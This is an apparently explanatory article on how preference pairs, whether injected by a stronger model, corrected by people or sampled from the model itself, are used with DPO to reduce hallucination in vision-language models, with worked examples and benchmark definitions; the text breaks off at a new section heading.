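# Injected versus sampled hallucination pairs in preference training of vision-language models

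## Hallucination, preference pairs and the benchmarks that measure them

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes an image as input. Given a photograph and a question, it writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call a statement in the reply a hallucination if the image does not support it. For example, the reply may mention an object that is not there, give an object the wrong colour, or misstate the relation between two objects. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators check models' replies to 146 prompts. The annotators found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the replies from GPT-4V, then the most advanced vision-language model.

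Preference training is a common remedy for hallucination. The developer starts from a model that already follows instructions and collects pairs of answers to the same image and question. One answer in each pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A stronger model can produce the rejected answer by deliberately writing errors into a correct one, which gives an injected pair. Alternatively, the developer can draw several answers from the model under training, check them against the image and rank them, which gives a sampled pair. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that the origin of the answers accounts for much of the difference in results between published methods.

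Suppose a model describes a photograph of a grey cat on a table beside a bowl as "a grey dog on a table beside a bowl and a chair". Two of the four objects in the description, the dog and the chair, are not in the photograph. The description includes two of the three objects that are in the photograph, the table and the bowl. Most of the scores in this field are based on counts like these.

### Why the models describe things that are not there

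Yang and colleagues divide a typical vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into visual tokens, and a connection module maps those tokens into the numerical space where the language model represents words. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time, based on the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far.

Developers train the language model on text alone before they attach it to the image encoder. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, name this separate pre-training as one reason for hallucination, because the combined model tends to rely on memorised text, or on text already in its context, at the expense of the image. For example, after the words "on a table beside a bowl and a", "chair" is a likely continuation whatever the photograph shows. The later training with images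 is small by comparison. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, learned from 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, while Flan, a text-only collection, has over 100 million examples.

Evidence for this explanation predates current models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. They compared the mistakes of image-captioning systems with each model's predictions. One system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only model's top prediction was "fork".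 The tested systems that hallucinated more also made mistakes that matched the word-only model's predictions more closely.

Models are especially prone to hallucinating objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted the objects that four models hallucinated on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. On average, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to the ten most frequent kinds. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% belonged to the ten kinds that most often accompany dining tables. These are correlations, and the two lists of ten probably overlap a good deal, so the figures do not show whether models hallucinate an object because it is common overall or because it often appears with dining tables.

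The training data also contribute errors. Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object coordinates, and some of those dialogues describe things the image does not contain. Sun and colleagues point out that the people who write demonstration answers do not know what the model can make out in a picture, so a model that imitates them learns to guess. Yu and colleagues note that random cropping, a standard way to vary training images, may cut an object out of the picture while the text still mentions it.

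In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model only imitates answers that someone considered good. Yu and colleagues argue that without negative feedback, the model does not learn a clear boundary between what the image supports and what merely sounds likely. The rejected answer in a preference pair is meant to teach the model that boundary.

### The loss in direct preference optimization

Most of the work on preference pairs for vision-language models uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text. Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. They also charged the model for drifting away from its starting point. With an image added, the quantity to maximise is

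$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,m,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $m$ the image, $y$ an answer and $r$ its reward. The model being trained assigns the whole answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)$, the product of its token probabilities. The same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL-divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

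Rafailov and colleagues build on a known result, that the best possible model under this objective has a closed form: it multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}+\beta\log Z(x,m)$$

The rescaling constant $Z$ is practically impossible to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question and the image, and both answers in a pair share those. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the subtraction $Z$ disappears, and with it the need for a separate reward model. What remains is the DPO loss, here in the form that Yang and colleagues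 give for images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose"). $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the dataset of pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

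Each fraction is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The loss depends on these fractions, not on which answer is more probable outright, and it falls as the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Suppose the chosen answer is "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" and the rejected answer is the one with the dog and the chair. Before the first update the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the cat answer and halves that of the dog answer, with $\beta=0.5$ the value of $\sigma$ rises to two thirds and the loss drops to 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, $\sigma$ rises only to 0.53 and the loss is still 0.63. A smaller $\beta$ therefore pushes the model further from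 the reference before the loss levels off. The constraint on drift is implicit in the reference model in the denominators, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and the formula has no separate penalty for it.

### Who writes the two answers

The loss does not restrict where $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that samples both responses from the reference model and has people label them, but they also expect developers to reuse existing public datasets. Research on vision-language models has settled on three ways of obtaining these pairs.

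| Pair | Who writes the chosen answer | Who writes the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | The dataset supplies it (the ground-truth answer) | A stronger model, by writing errors into the chosen answer |
| Sampled | The model being trained | The model being trained; a judge decides which answer is more faithful |
| Corrected | A person or a stronger model, by editing the rejected answer | The model being trained |

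For the cat photograph, an injected pair might use the dataset's "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" as the chosen answer and "a grey cat under a table beside a bowl" as the rejected one. The rejected answer is wrong, but the model may never have been likely to make that error. A sampled pair might prefer "a grey cat on a table beside a chair" to the answer with both the dog and the chair. The chosen answer is better but still includes the hallucinated chair. In a corrected pair, an editor takes the model's own sentence, changes "dog" to "cat" and deletes the chair.

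RLHF-V is the standard example of building preference pairs by correcting a model's answers. Yu and colleagues used Muffin, the model they went on to train, to answer about 1,400 prompts, then asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated segments. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Wrong objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20.3% and wrong numbers for 16.5%. Because the original and corrected answers share most of their wording, they differ almost entirely in the hallucinated content. Two independently sampled answers also differ in phrasing, which Yu and colleagues regard as noise that training has to average out.

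Amirloo and colleagues instead sort the same datasets by whether someone ranked finished answers or constructed one answer from the other. Injection and correction both count as construction, although injection adds errors and correction removes them. A ranked pair is not necessarily a sampled pair as the table defines it. VLFeedback, a dataset of 80,000 examples, contains answers from twelve models, graded by GPT-4V, so most of the answers come from models other than the one being trained.

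Yang and colleagues call this last distinction on-policy versus off-policy. An answer is on-policy if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)>\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold, and off-policy if its probability under the reference model is low or close to zero. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses actions, here tokens.) An older, stricter usage depends on which model generated the data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls a method on-policy when the model that generates the data is the one being trained. Under this usage, answers sampled once before training become off-policy as soon as the model changes. Yang and colleagues disregard this change because, they argue, fine-tuning shifts the probabilities only a little.

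Yang and colleagues' threshold for on-policy answers is best read as relative to answer length. A 60-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.8 is typical of the model, yet its total probability is about 1.5 in a million. Both answers in a sampled pair are on-policy because the model generated them. An editor's correction may not be, even when it changes only a few words, because the model may have given those words very low probabilities. They also count a ground-truth answer as on-policy if the model was already trained on it in supervised fine-tuning.

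### What the benchmarks count

The oldest measure still in use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. It uses a synonym list to map the words of a caption to the 80 COCO objects, so "player" counts as a person, and it avoids counting "hot dog" as a dog. It then checks each object against the image's labels and human captions. The object-level score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. The sentence-level score is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. The description of the cat photograph scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, at the object level, and counts as one hallucinated response. CHAIR ignores the adjective "grey" because it checks only objects. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still reports both scores, for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

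**Object HalBench** applies the same idea to long descriptions. In the version Yu and colleagues use, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts asking for detail, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. The response-level rate is the number of descriptions with a hallucinated object divided by the number that mention any COCO object. The object-level rate, which Yu and colleagues call mention-level, is the number of false mentions divided by the number of all mentions of COCO objects.

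**AMBER** comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, who gathered 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free collections to avoid pictures that models had trained on. Annotators listed the visible objects in each, down to the carpet and the floor. They also listed objects that are absent but that a model would be likely to imagine there. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image.", and a language toolkit, with no language model involved, picks out the nouns. Four scores follow:

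- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent. The cat description scores 50%.
- Cover, or coverage, is the share of the objects really in the image that the answer mentions. If the annotators listed only cat, table and bowl, the description scores 2 out of 3.
- Hal is 1 if the answer contains any absent object and 0 otherwise, so the average over all answers is a hallucination rate. The description scores 1.
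- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on the list of likely imaginings. If that list has the chair but not the dog, the description scores 25%.

The answer "a table" would lower CHAIR to zero but would also lower coverage to 1 out of 3, so the two should be read together. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) pairs Hal with coverage for the same reason. It describes Hal as including attribute and relation errors, whereas the formula of Wang and colleagues counts only objects. Wang and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5, a successor of LLaVA, at 7.8% on CHAIR, 51.0% on coverage, 36.4% on Hal and 4.2% on Cog. AMBER also has yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, which are scored separately.

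AMBER and Object HalBench combine their counts differently, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). AMBER scores each answer and averages the scores, while Object HalBench pools the mentions from all answers before computing a rate. The cat description scores 50%, and a second answer that names ten objects, all of them present, would score 0%. AMBER's method averages these to 25%, and pooling gives 2 false mentions out of 14, or 14%.

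**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to rate replies instead of counting hallucinations. It has 96 questions, each about a different image, in eight types that include counting, spatial relations, comparisons and questions about an absent object. (For the cat photograph, a question of this last type would be "What breed is the dog on the table?", and the right reply is that there is no dog.) Sun and colleagues selected questions on which the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. Because GPT-4's public interface did not accept images in 2023, GPT-4 receives the names of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer for comparison. It rates each reply from 0 to 6. A reply with any hallucination gets at most 2, however informative it is. A reply without hallucination gets 3 if it is uninformative and up to 6 if it is very informative and reasons well. The LLaVA model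 used to select the questions averaged 1.11.

**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having it describe the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about absent ones, which are chosen in one of three ways. The random setting draws any object that the image lacks, the popular setting takes the absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial setting takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. For the cat on the table, the random setting could pick a surfboard, while the adversarial setting would more likely pick the chair. Results are usually reported as accuracy, F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers, and the share of questions the model answers with "yes". That share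 helps identify models that say yes too often. Under random selection, MultiModal-GPT had a recall of 100% but an accuracy of only 50.03%, because it said yes to practically everything.

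## How a stronger model writes errors into correct answers

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) made injected pairs by having GPT-4V write errors into the answers of 17,000 examples from an existing dataset. They called the method POVID, for "Preference Optimization in VLLM with AI-Generated Dispreferences". A VLLM is a vision-language model, and a dispreference is a rejected answer.

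Zhou and colleagues worried mainly about pairs in which both answers are wrong, like the sampled pair whose chosen answer still puts a chair beside the cat. They argue that a model trained on such pairs may fail to match text to image. Human correction, as in RLHF-V, avoids the problem, but they considered it too costly.

### What GPT-4V receives and what it returns

The 17,000 examples are a random sample of LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of synthetic dialogues that LLaVA had already trained on. They include requests for captions, simple questions about the image, and questions that need a few steps of reasoning. The dataset's answer serves as the chosen one. Amirloo and colleagues note that this removes the need to rank answers but assumes that the original answer is the preferred one.

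GPT-4V then receives the image, the question and the dataset's answer, along with one of two prompts. The prompt for captions requests "one highly confusing response" that keeps the main meaning of the original but is wrong about the image. It suggests several kinds of error. For the photograph of the grey cat, GPT-4V could return any of these:

- "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl and a spoon", which adds an absent object that often appears in such scenes
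- "two grey cats on a table beside a bowl", which changes the number
- "a grey cat under a table beside a bowl", which changes a relation
- "a white cat on a table beside a bowl", which changes an attribute

One rejected caption can combine several of these errors. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the original caption describes two men in a small boat, one standing and one rowing, with a television on board. In GPT-4V's version, the men have fishing poles, the man who was standing is seated, and both are watching the television. Most of the other wording stays the same.

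For questions that need reasoning, the second prompt has GPT-4V write the answer as a reason followed by a result, then write a second version with errors in the reason. GPT-4V changes the result only if the faulty reason would lead to a different one. Suppose the question is whether the cat could knock over the bowl, and the chosen answer is "The cat is on the table beside the bowl, so yes." A rejected answer could be "The cat is under the table, so no." Another could be "A dog is on the table beside the bowl, so yes," where the result is right and only the description of the image is wrong. For short factual questions, GPT-4V replaces the answer with a false one.

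As a side effect, this second prompt also changes the chosen answer slightly, because GPT-4V rearranges the dataset's original answer into the reason-and-result format.

Zhou and colleagues describe no check, by a person or a second model, that each edited answer is false or that GPT-4V changed only what it had to.

### What the injected pairs achieved

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) on the injected pairs alone. In a fourth epoch, they added rejected text that the model itself produced from a noisy copy of the image. The whole procedure took about 6 hours on a single GPU according to the paper's main text, but 20 according to its appendix.

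The POVID paper also trains the same base model using DPO on three existing preference datasets. The table compares those results with POVID's. Lower is better for CHAIR, and higher is better for POPE and MMHal-Bench.

| Preference data | CHAIR, sentence level (%) | CHAIR, object level (%) | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| VLFeedback, ranked by GPT-4V | 56.3 | 11.4 | 83.72 | 2.62 |
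| Sun and colleagues' pairs, ranked by people | 54.0 | 9.3 | 81.50 | 2.53 |
| RLHF-V, corrected by people | 44.6 | 7.9 | 86.20 | 2.59 |
| POVID, injected pairs only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| POVID, both stages | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Training on injected pairs alone reduced the share of captions containing a hallucinated object by about two fifths and halved the object-level hallucination rate. POPE scores, which come from yes-or-no questions about named objects, barely changed, so the benefit was mostly limited to free-form image descriptions.

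These were strong results for data that needed no human labor, but they are weaker evidence that injection is a better way to make pairs. The datasets differ in size (RLHF-V's is far smaller than POVID's), in their questions and in who wrote the chosen answers, and any of these differences could explain some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the length or coverage of the captions, so part of the drop in CHAIR may come from sparser descriptions.

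The injected pairs did no visible harm on general benchmarks. Scores rose from 63.4 to 67.5 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 varied images, and from 63.0 to 64.7 on MMBench, a broader test of perception and reasoning. The starting scores come from the paper's main comparison. Its table of POVID's separate stages gives different scores for the untrained model. They match the VLFeedback scores on all four general benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

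### HALVA's phrase-by-phrase substitutions

POVID let GPT-4V edit correct answers fairly freely. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) allowed only one-for-one substitutions, so every false phrase has a true counterpart in the correct answer. They call the resulting models HALVA (Hallucination Attenuated Language and Vision Assistant).

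The images come from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 pictures with detailed annotations of objects. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, uses each image and its annotations to write the correct answers, which are one-sentence captions, short descriptions and long descriptions. A stronger model therefore helps produce both answers in each pair, although the annotations constrain what it writes in the correct one.

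Sarkar and colleagues generated the false phrases in two ways. For about 9,000 examples, they replaced a true concept with one that often occurs alongside it in a large dataset of labeled objects. For another 11,000, they prompted a language model to propose the replacement, which allows concepts outside any fixed list. The remaining 1,500 examples are yes/no questions with the answer flipped. In the paper's main illustration, a young man in a white shirt and blue jeans skateboarding in a skate park becomes a young woman in a black dress and red sneakers rollerblading in a roller rink.

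Co-occurrence is a sensible source of replacements. Sarkar and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 mentioning a toothpick when describing a picture of a knife, fork and spoon, and wrongly confirming that there is a tie in a picture of a wedding cake. Li and colleagues' counts for dining tables fit this pattern. For the cat photograph, a list of things that accompany tables and bowls might supply "cup", which gives the pair "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" and "a grey cat on a table beside a cup". A swap cannot append "and a chair" to the sentence, as GPT-4V can in POVID.

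### A loss on the altered phrases only

Knowing exactly which phrases changed allowed Sarkar and colleagues to replace DPO with a loss on those phrases:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of altered phrases, $c_i$ is a correct phrase and $h_i$ is the false phrase that replaces it. $P(c_i)$ is the product of the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the phrase's tokens, each based on the image, the question and the answer up to that point. $P(h_i)$ is the same product for the false phrase, so the probability of a second error in a sentence is conditioned on the first. For example, the model scores "black dress" after "A young woman in a", which already contains the first error.

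Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_a$ alone could pull the model far from its starting point, so a second term holds it back:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{j}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m,y_{<j})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m,y_{<j})\right]$$

Here $y$ is a correct answer, either the one in the pair or another, and $y_{<j}$ is the part of it before token $j$. At each position, the term compares the reference model's next-token probabilities with those of the model being trained. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_a+\alpha\mathcal{L}_d$, with $\alpha=0.4$ for the 7B model. When Sarkar and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 0.01, one caption kept repeating a phrase about a white house and a pink house.

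Each term in the phrase loss equals $-\log\sigma(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i))$, the same function as in the DPO loss with $\beta=1$. But this part of the formula omits the reference model, and that changes which pairs matter at the start of training. Suppose that after "a grey cat" the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6 and "under" 0.02. The phrase loss for that pair is only 0.03, because the model already strongly prefers the right word. If "bowl" and "cup" each have a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.69. DPO would begin at 0.69 for both pairs, since it measures only the change from the reference model.

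Sarkar and colleagues also stress that DPO penalizes every token of the rejected answer, while their loss penalizes only the false phrases. This somewhat overstates the difference for a lightly edited pair, because the words before the first edit have the same context in both answers, so their contributions to the DPO loss cancel exactly. In the pair with "on" and "under", "a grey cat" cancels, but "a table beside a bowl" stays in the loss because it follows different words in the two answers. When the description is long and the first edit comes early, a lot of irrelevant text can stay in the loss this way.

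After training on 21,500 examples, the 7B LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less on AMBER and described slightly more of what the images showed. CHAIR fell from 7.8% to 6.6% and Hal from 36.4% to 32.2%, while coverage rose from 51.0% to 53.0%. HA-DPO, an earlier DPO method, had a similar CHAIR score (6.7%) and a lower Hal (30.9%), but its coverage fell to 49.8%.

The 13B model's descriptions hardly improved, as CHAIR fell from 6.6% to 6.4% and Hal from 30.5% to 30.4%. Both sizes gained much more on AMBER's yes/no questions, where F1 rose from 74.7% to 83.4% for the 7B model and from 73.1% to 86.5% for the 13B model. The 1,500 flipped yes/no answers in the training data may explain part of that gain. Since HALVA differs from HA-DPO in both its data and its loss, we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

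### Why developers choose injection

Injection takes little work, and the developer knows which answer is worse before training starts because an edit made it worse. With sampled answers, someone must first find the hallucinations, and a judge that misses a detail, such as a chair beside a cat, may prefer the wrong answer. Injection needs no such judge, but the developer must trust whoever wrote the original answer and the model that edited it.

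The developer can also choose which errors to insert and where. If the model being trained often confuses left and right, the developer can prompt the stronger model to write wrong positions. If it invents cutlery, the developer can pick cutlery to add from a list of objects that often appear together in kitchens. With sampling, the developer has to wait for the model being trained to make the mistake.

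Another attraction is that the two answers can match in style and length, so that little besides the facts separates them. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this by placing one of their pairs next to one from HA-DPO, both about a snowboarder in mid-air. In the HA-DPO pair the rejected answer is a complete rewording, with "electrifying" for "exciting" and "showcasing" for "exhibiting", and the two descriptions agree on nearly every fact. A model could learn a taste in adjectives from such a pair. In the HALVA pair, every difference is a substituted word or phrase. (Sarkar and colleagues picked the examples, so they show what can happen and not how often.)

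### Faults in the pairs

The preference label is only as reliable as the original answer, and the LLaVA dialogues that supply POVID's chosen answers contain hallucinations. If a caption mentions a chair that isn't in the image, GPT-4V will probably copy the chair into the rejected answer, and the pair doesn't clearly train the model to leave it out. The label can even be reversed. If the caption says the cat is under the table when it is on top, GPT-4V, which is given the image, may correct the relation while editing it, so that the correct answer becomes the rejected one.

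An edit can also fail to create an error. Changing "bowl" to "cup" makes the sentence false only if the image contains no cup. Sarkar and colleagues require that the replacement be absent from the image. But annotators rarely list every object, so one missing from the annotations may still be in the image.

Editing can also leave traces in the text. HALVA's snowboarder becomes a skier who "has a blue water in the background" and wears a black and white hat on his right hand, errors that a reader can notice without seeing the photograph. POVID's edits read more smoothly, but the false caption for the boat is 107 words long, compared with 89 for the original, because GPT-4V mentions the new fishing poles three times. If rejected answers are often clumsier or longer than chosen ones, the model can lower the training loss by avoiding clumsy or long text, without attending more to the image. Neither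 group reports the obvious test of how well a text-only classifier can pick out the rejected answer.

### How close the injected errors come to the model's own

The most serious doubt about this method is that a model may learn little from avoiding mistakes it would never have made. GPT-4V writes errors that seem plausible for a scene, but it has no record of what LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong.

A direct measurement would count the errors in the base model's own captions by type and compare them with the injected ones. Zhou and colleagues did not do this or report how GPT-4V's edits divide among objects, relations and attributes. RLHF-V provides half of the comparison, since most of its human corrections to Muffin's answers concerned objects, positions and numbers. POVID's caption prompt mentions all of these kinds of error, so the types are at least realistic. This does not show whether GPT-4V gives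 a particular photograph the same false object that LLaVA-1.5 would.

HALVA's training curves suggest indirectly that many of the false phrases were credible alternatives to the correct ones. The phrase loss would start near zero if LLaVA-1.5 strongly preferred the correct phrases before this training, and at 0.69 if it had no preference. In Sarkar and colleagues' plots, the average loss starts a little under 0.6, so the model had only a mild preference for the correct phrases. It still might not have written the false ones itself, because the loss only compares the two phrases with each other, and both may be improbable in a sentence composed by Gemini.

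Some researchers avoid outside editors for this reason. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, train on video captions with a contrastive loss instead of DPO, but they also need false captions to contrast with true ones. They decided against prompting a model such as GPT-4 for these because they wanted the errors to reflect the false associations inside the model under training. Instead, they have that model write the most probable caption it can without using the objects and actions in the correct caption, their synonyms, or broader terms for them.

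## How a model's own answers are sampled, checked and ranked

In a sampled pair, the rejected answer contains a mistake the model has just made, so no outside editor has to guess which mistakes it tends to make. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, checks them against the image, and picks a better and a worse one. Prompts that give no usable pair are dropped. The developer then trains the model on the remaining pairs with DPO, and can repeat the process with the updated model.

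Recent methods use another model or object detectors to judge the sampled answers. They differ mainly in how they do this judging, and many of the faults in sampled pairs come from this step.

### Drawing the answers

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples answers using the same image, question and sampling settings, changing only the random seed. These answers share a style and vocabulary, so the difference within a pair is more likely to be in content. They match less closely than the answers in an injected pair, since two samples may mention different objects in a different order.

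Long descriptions make this harder because few of them are free of errors. If each sentence independently had a 70% chance of being correct, only 17% of five-sentence descriptions would be correct throughout. SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), therefore samples one sentence at a time. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence. After the check, the method adds a correct candidate to the description so far, and the model continues. One photograph can yield several pairs this way, each with its own error-free opening.

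Another reason to work sentence by sentence is that errors in one sentence can affect later ones. Peng and colleagues found that hallucinated objects become more common towards the end of a caption, and that removing them from the second sentence also reduced them in later ones. They then tried the check without any training, having LLaVA-1.5 generate five candidates for each sentence and using a detector to pick one without hallucinated objects. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%. So the model can often write a correct sentence even when its default output contains an error. But sampling so many sentences makes every answer slow, so Peng and colleagues moved the check into training.

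Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, give the model some help before it answers. Their method, ViPSy, prepares a list of objects, which they call a visual cue, in four steps:

1. The model being trained writes eight captions of the photograph.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, makes a new picture from each caption.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, compares each new picture with the original and lists what they share.
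4. The same large model merges the eight lists into one.

The reasoning is that objects actually in the photograph should appear repeatedly in the comparisons. For the cat photograph, the merged list might contain a grey cat, a table and a bowl. If a caption wrongly mentioned a chair, the generator would probably draw one, but the comparison with the original should remove it. The model then samples eight descriptions with the list in its prompt. The list is left out during DPO, so the model has to learn to write such descriptions from the image alone.

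Most of the improvement does not depend on cues. Nam and Jeong average five hallucination rates from Object HalBench and AMBER. For the 7B LLaVA-1.5, this average was 25.24 before preference training, 7.14 after training on samples drawn without cues, and 3.72 with the full method. On Object HalBench alone, the response-level rate was 7.6% without cues and 4.0% with them.

The need for the synthetic pictures is less clear. When Nam and Jeong replaced them with crops of the original photograph, the average was 4.76, about 70% of the cue's benefit. A crop adds no new visual content, so much of the benefit may come from giving a 7-billion-parameter model a 72-billion-parameter model's description of the image.

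The cue also complicates the claim that these answers are on-policy. The model generated them from a prompt that contained extra information, but DPO computes their probability without it. A word that was likely when the list included "bowl" may be much less likely given the photograph alone.

Drawing more samples per prompt reduced ViPSy's hallucinations only modestly. Its response-level rate on Object HalBench, averaged over five runs per setting, was 4.7% with two samples, 3.7% with eight and 3.3% with sixteen.

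### Four ways of checking

RLAIF-V breaks each answer into small claims. A language model extracts the factual statements, leaves out opinions, and turns each statement into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, then receives the image and the question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as false. The score of an answer $y$ is

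$$S(y)=-n_{\mathrm{rej}}(y)$$

where $n_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the number of false claims. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and the method keeps at most two random pairs per prompt.

SENTINEL checks only objects. A parser turns each candidate sentence into short relations such as "cat, sit on, chair", and simple language tools keep the nouns that name concrete things. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, then look for each object in the photograph. Both accept free text, so they are not limited to COCO's 80 object categories. An object counts as hallucinated if both detectors miss it and as real if both find it. If they disagree, the method ignores the object. A sentence with a hallucinated object can serve as the rejected sentence. The chosen sentence must contain no hallucinated object and must mention something the description has already introduced.

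A third approach scores each answer as a whole. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, turned Qwen2-VL-7B into a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer contains any hallucination. The classifier receives the image, the question, the dataset's ground-truth answer and the answer to be checked. Of five sampled answers, the one with the lowest probability becomes the chosen answer if that probability is below 0.5, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer if its probability is at least 0.5.

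In ViPSy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives the photograph and all eight candidates together and picks the best and the worst. For the worst, it is prompted to choose an answer that is plausible but unsupported, rather than one that is just short or generic.

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 gives five different answers about the photograph of the cat. The table shows the results if every judge works perfectly and each mistake counts once.

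| Answer | RLAIF-V: false claims | SENTINEL | Classifier | ViPSy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" | 0 | correct | correct | best |
| "a grey cat on a table" | 0 | correct | correct | |
| "a grey cat under a table beside a bowl" | 1 | correct | hallucinated | |
| "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl and a chair" | 1 | hallucinated | hallucinated | |
| "a grey dog on a table beside a bowl and a chair" | 2 | hallucinated | hallucinated | worst |

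SENTINEL accepts the sentence that puts the cat under the table, because the cat, the table and the bowl are all in the photograph, and could use that sentence as the chosen one in a preference pair. The detectors cannot catch a wrong relation between objects. A wrong colour would also pass, because the parser keeps only the object.

Counting false claims has a different weakness, which is that an answer can score well by leaving things out. "A grey cat on a table" scores as well as the fuller description. Yu, Zhang and colleagues discard pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. This controls length, but a long answer can still mention few objects. The count also depends on how the language model splits the answer into claims. "The dog is grey" and "the dog is on the table" are two claims, and a judge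 that finds no dog in the image may reject both, which counts one mistake twice.

### How often the judge is wrong

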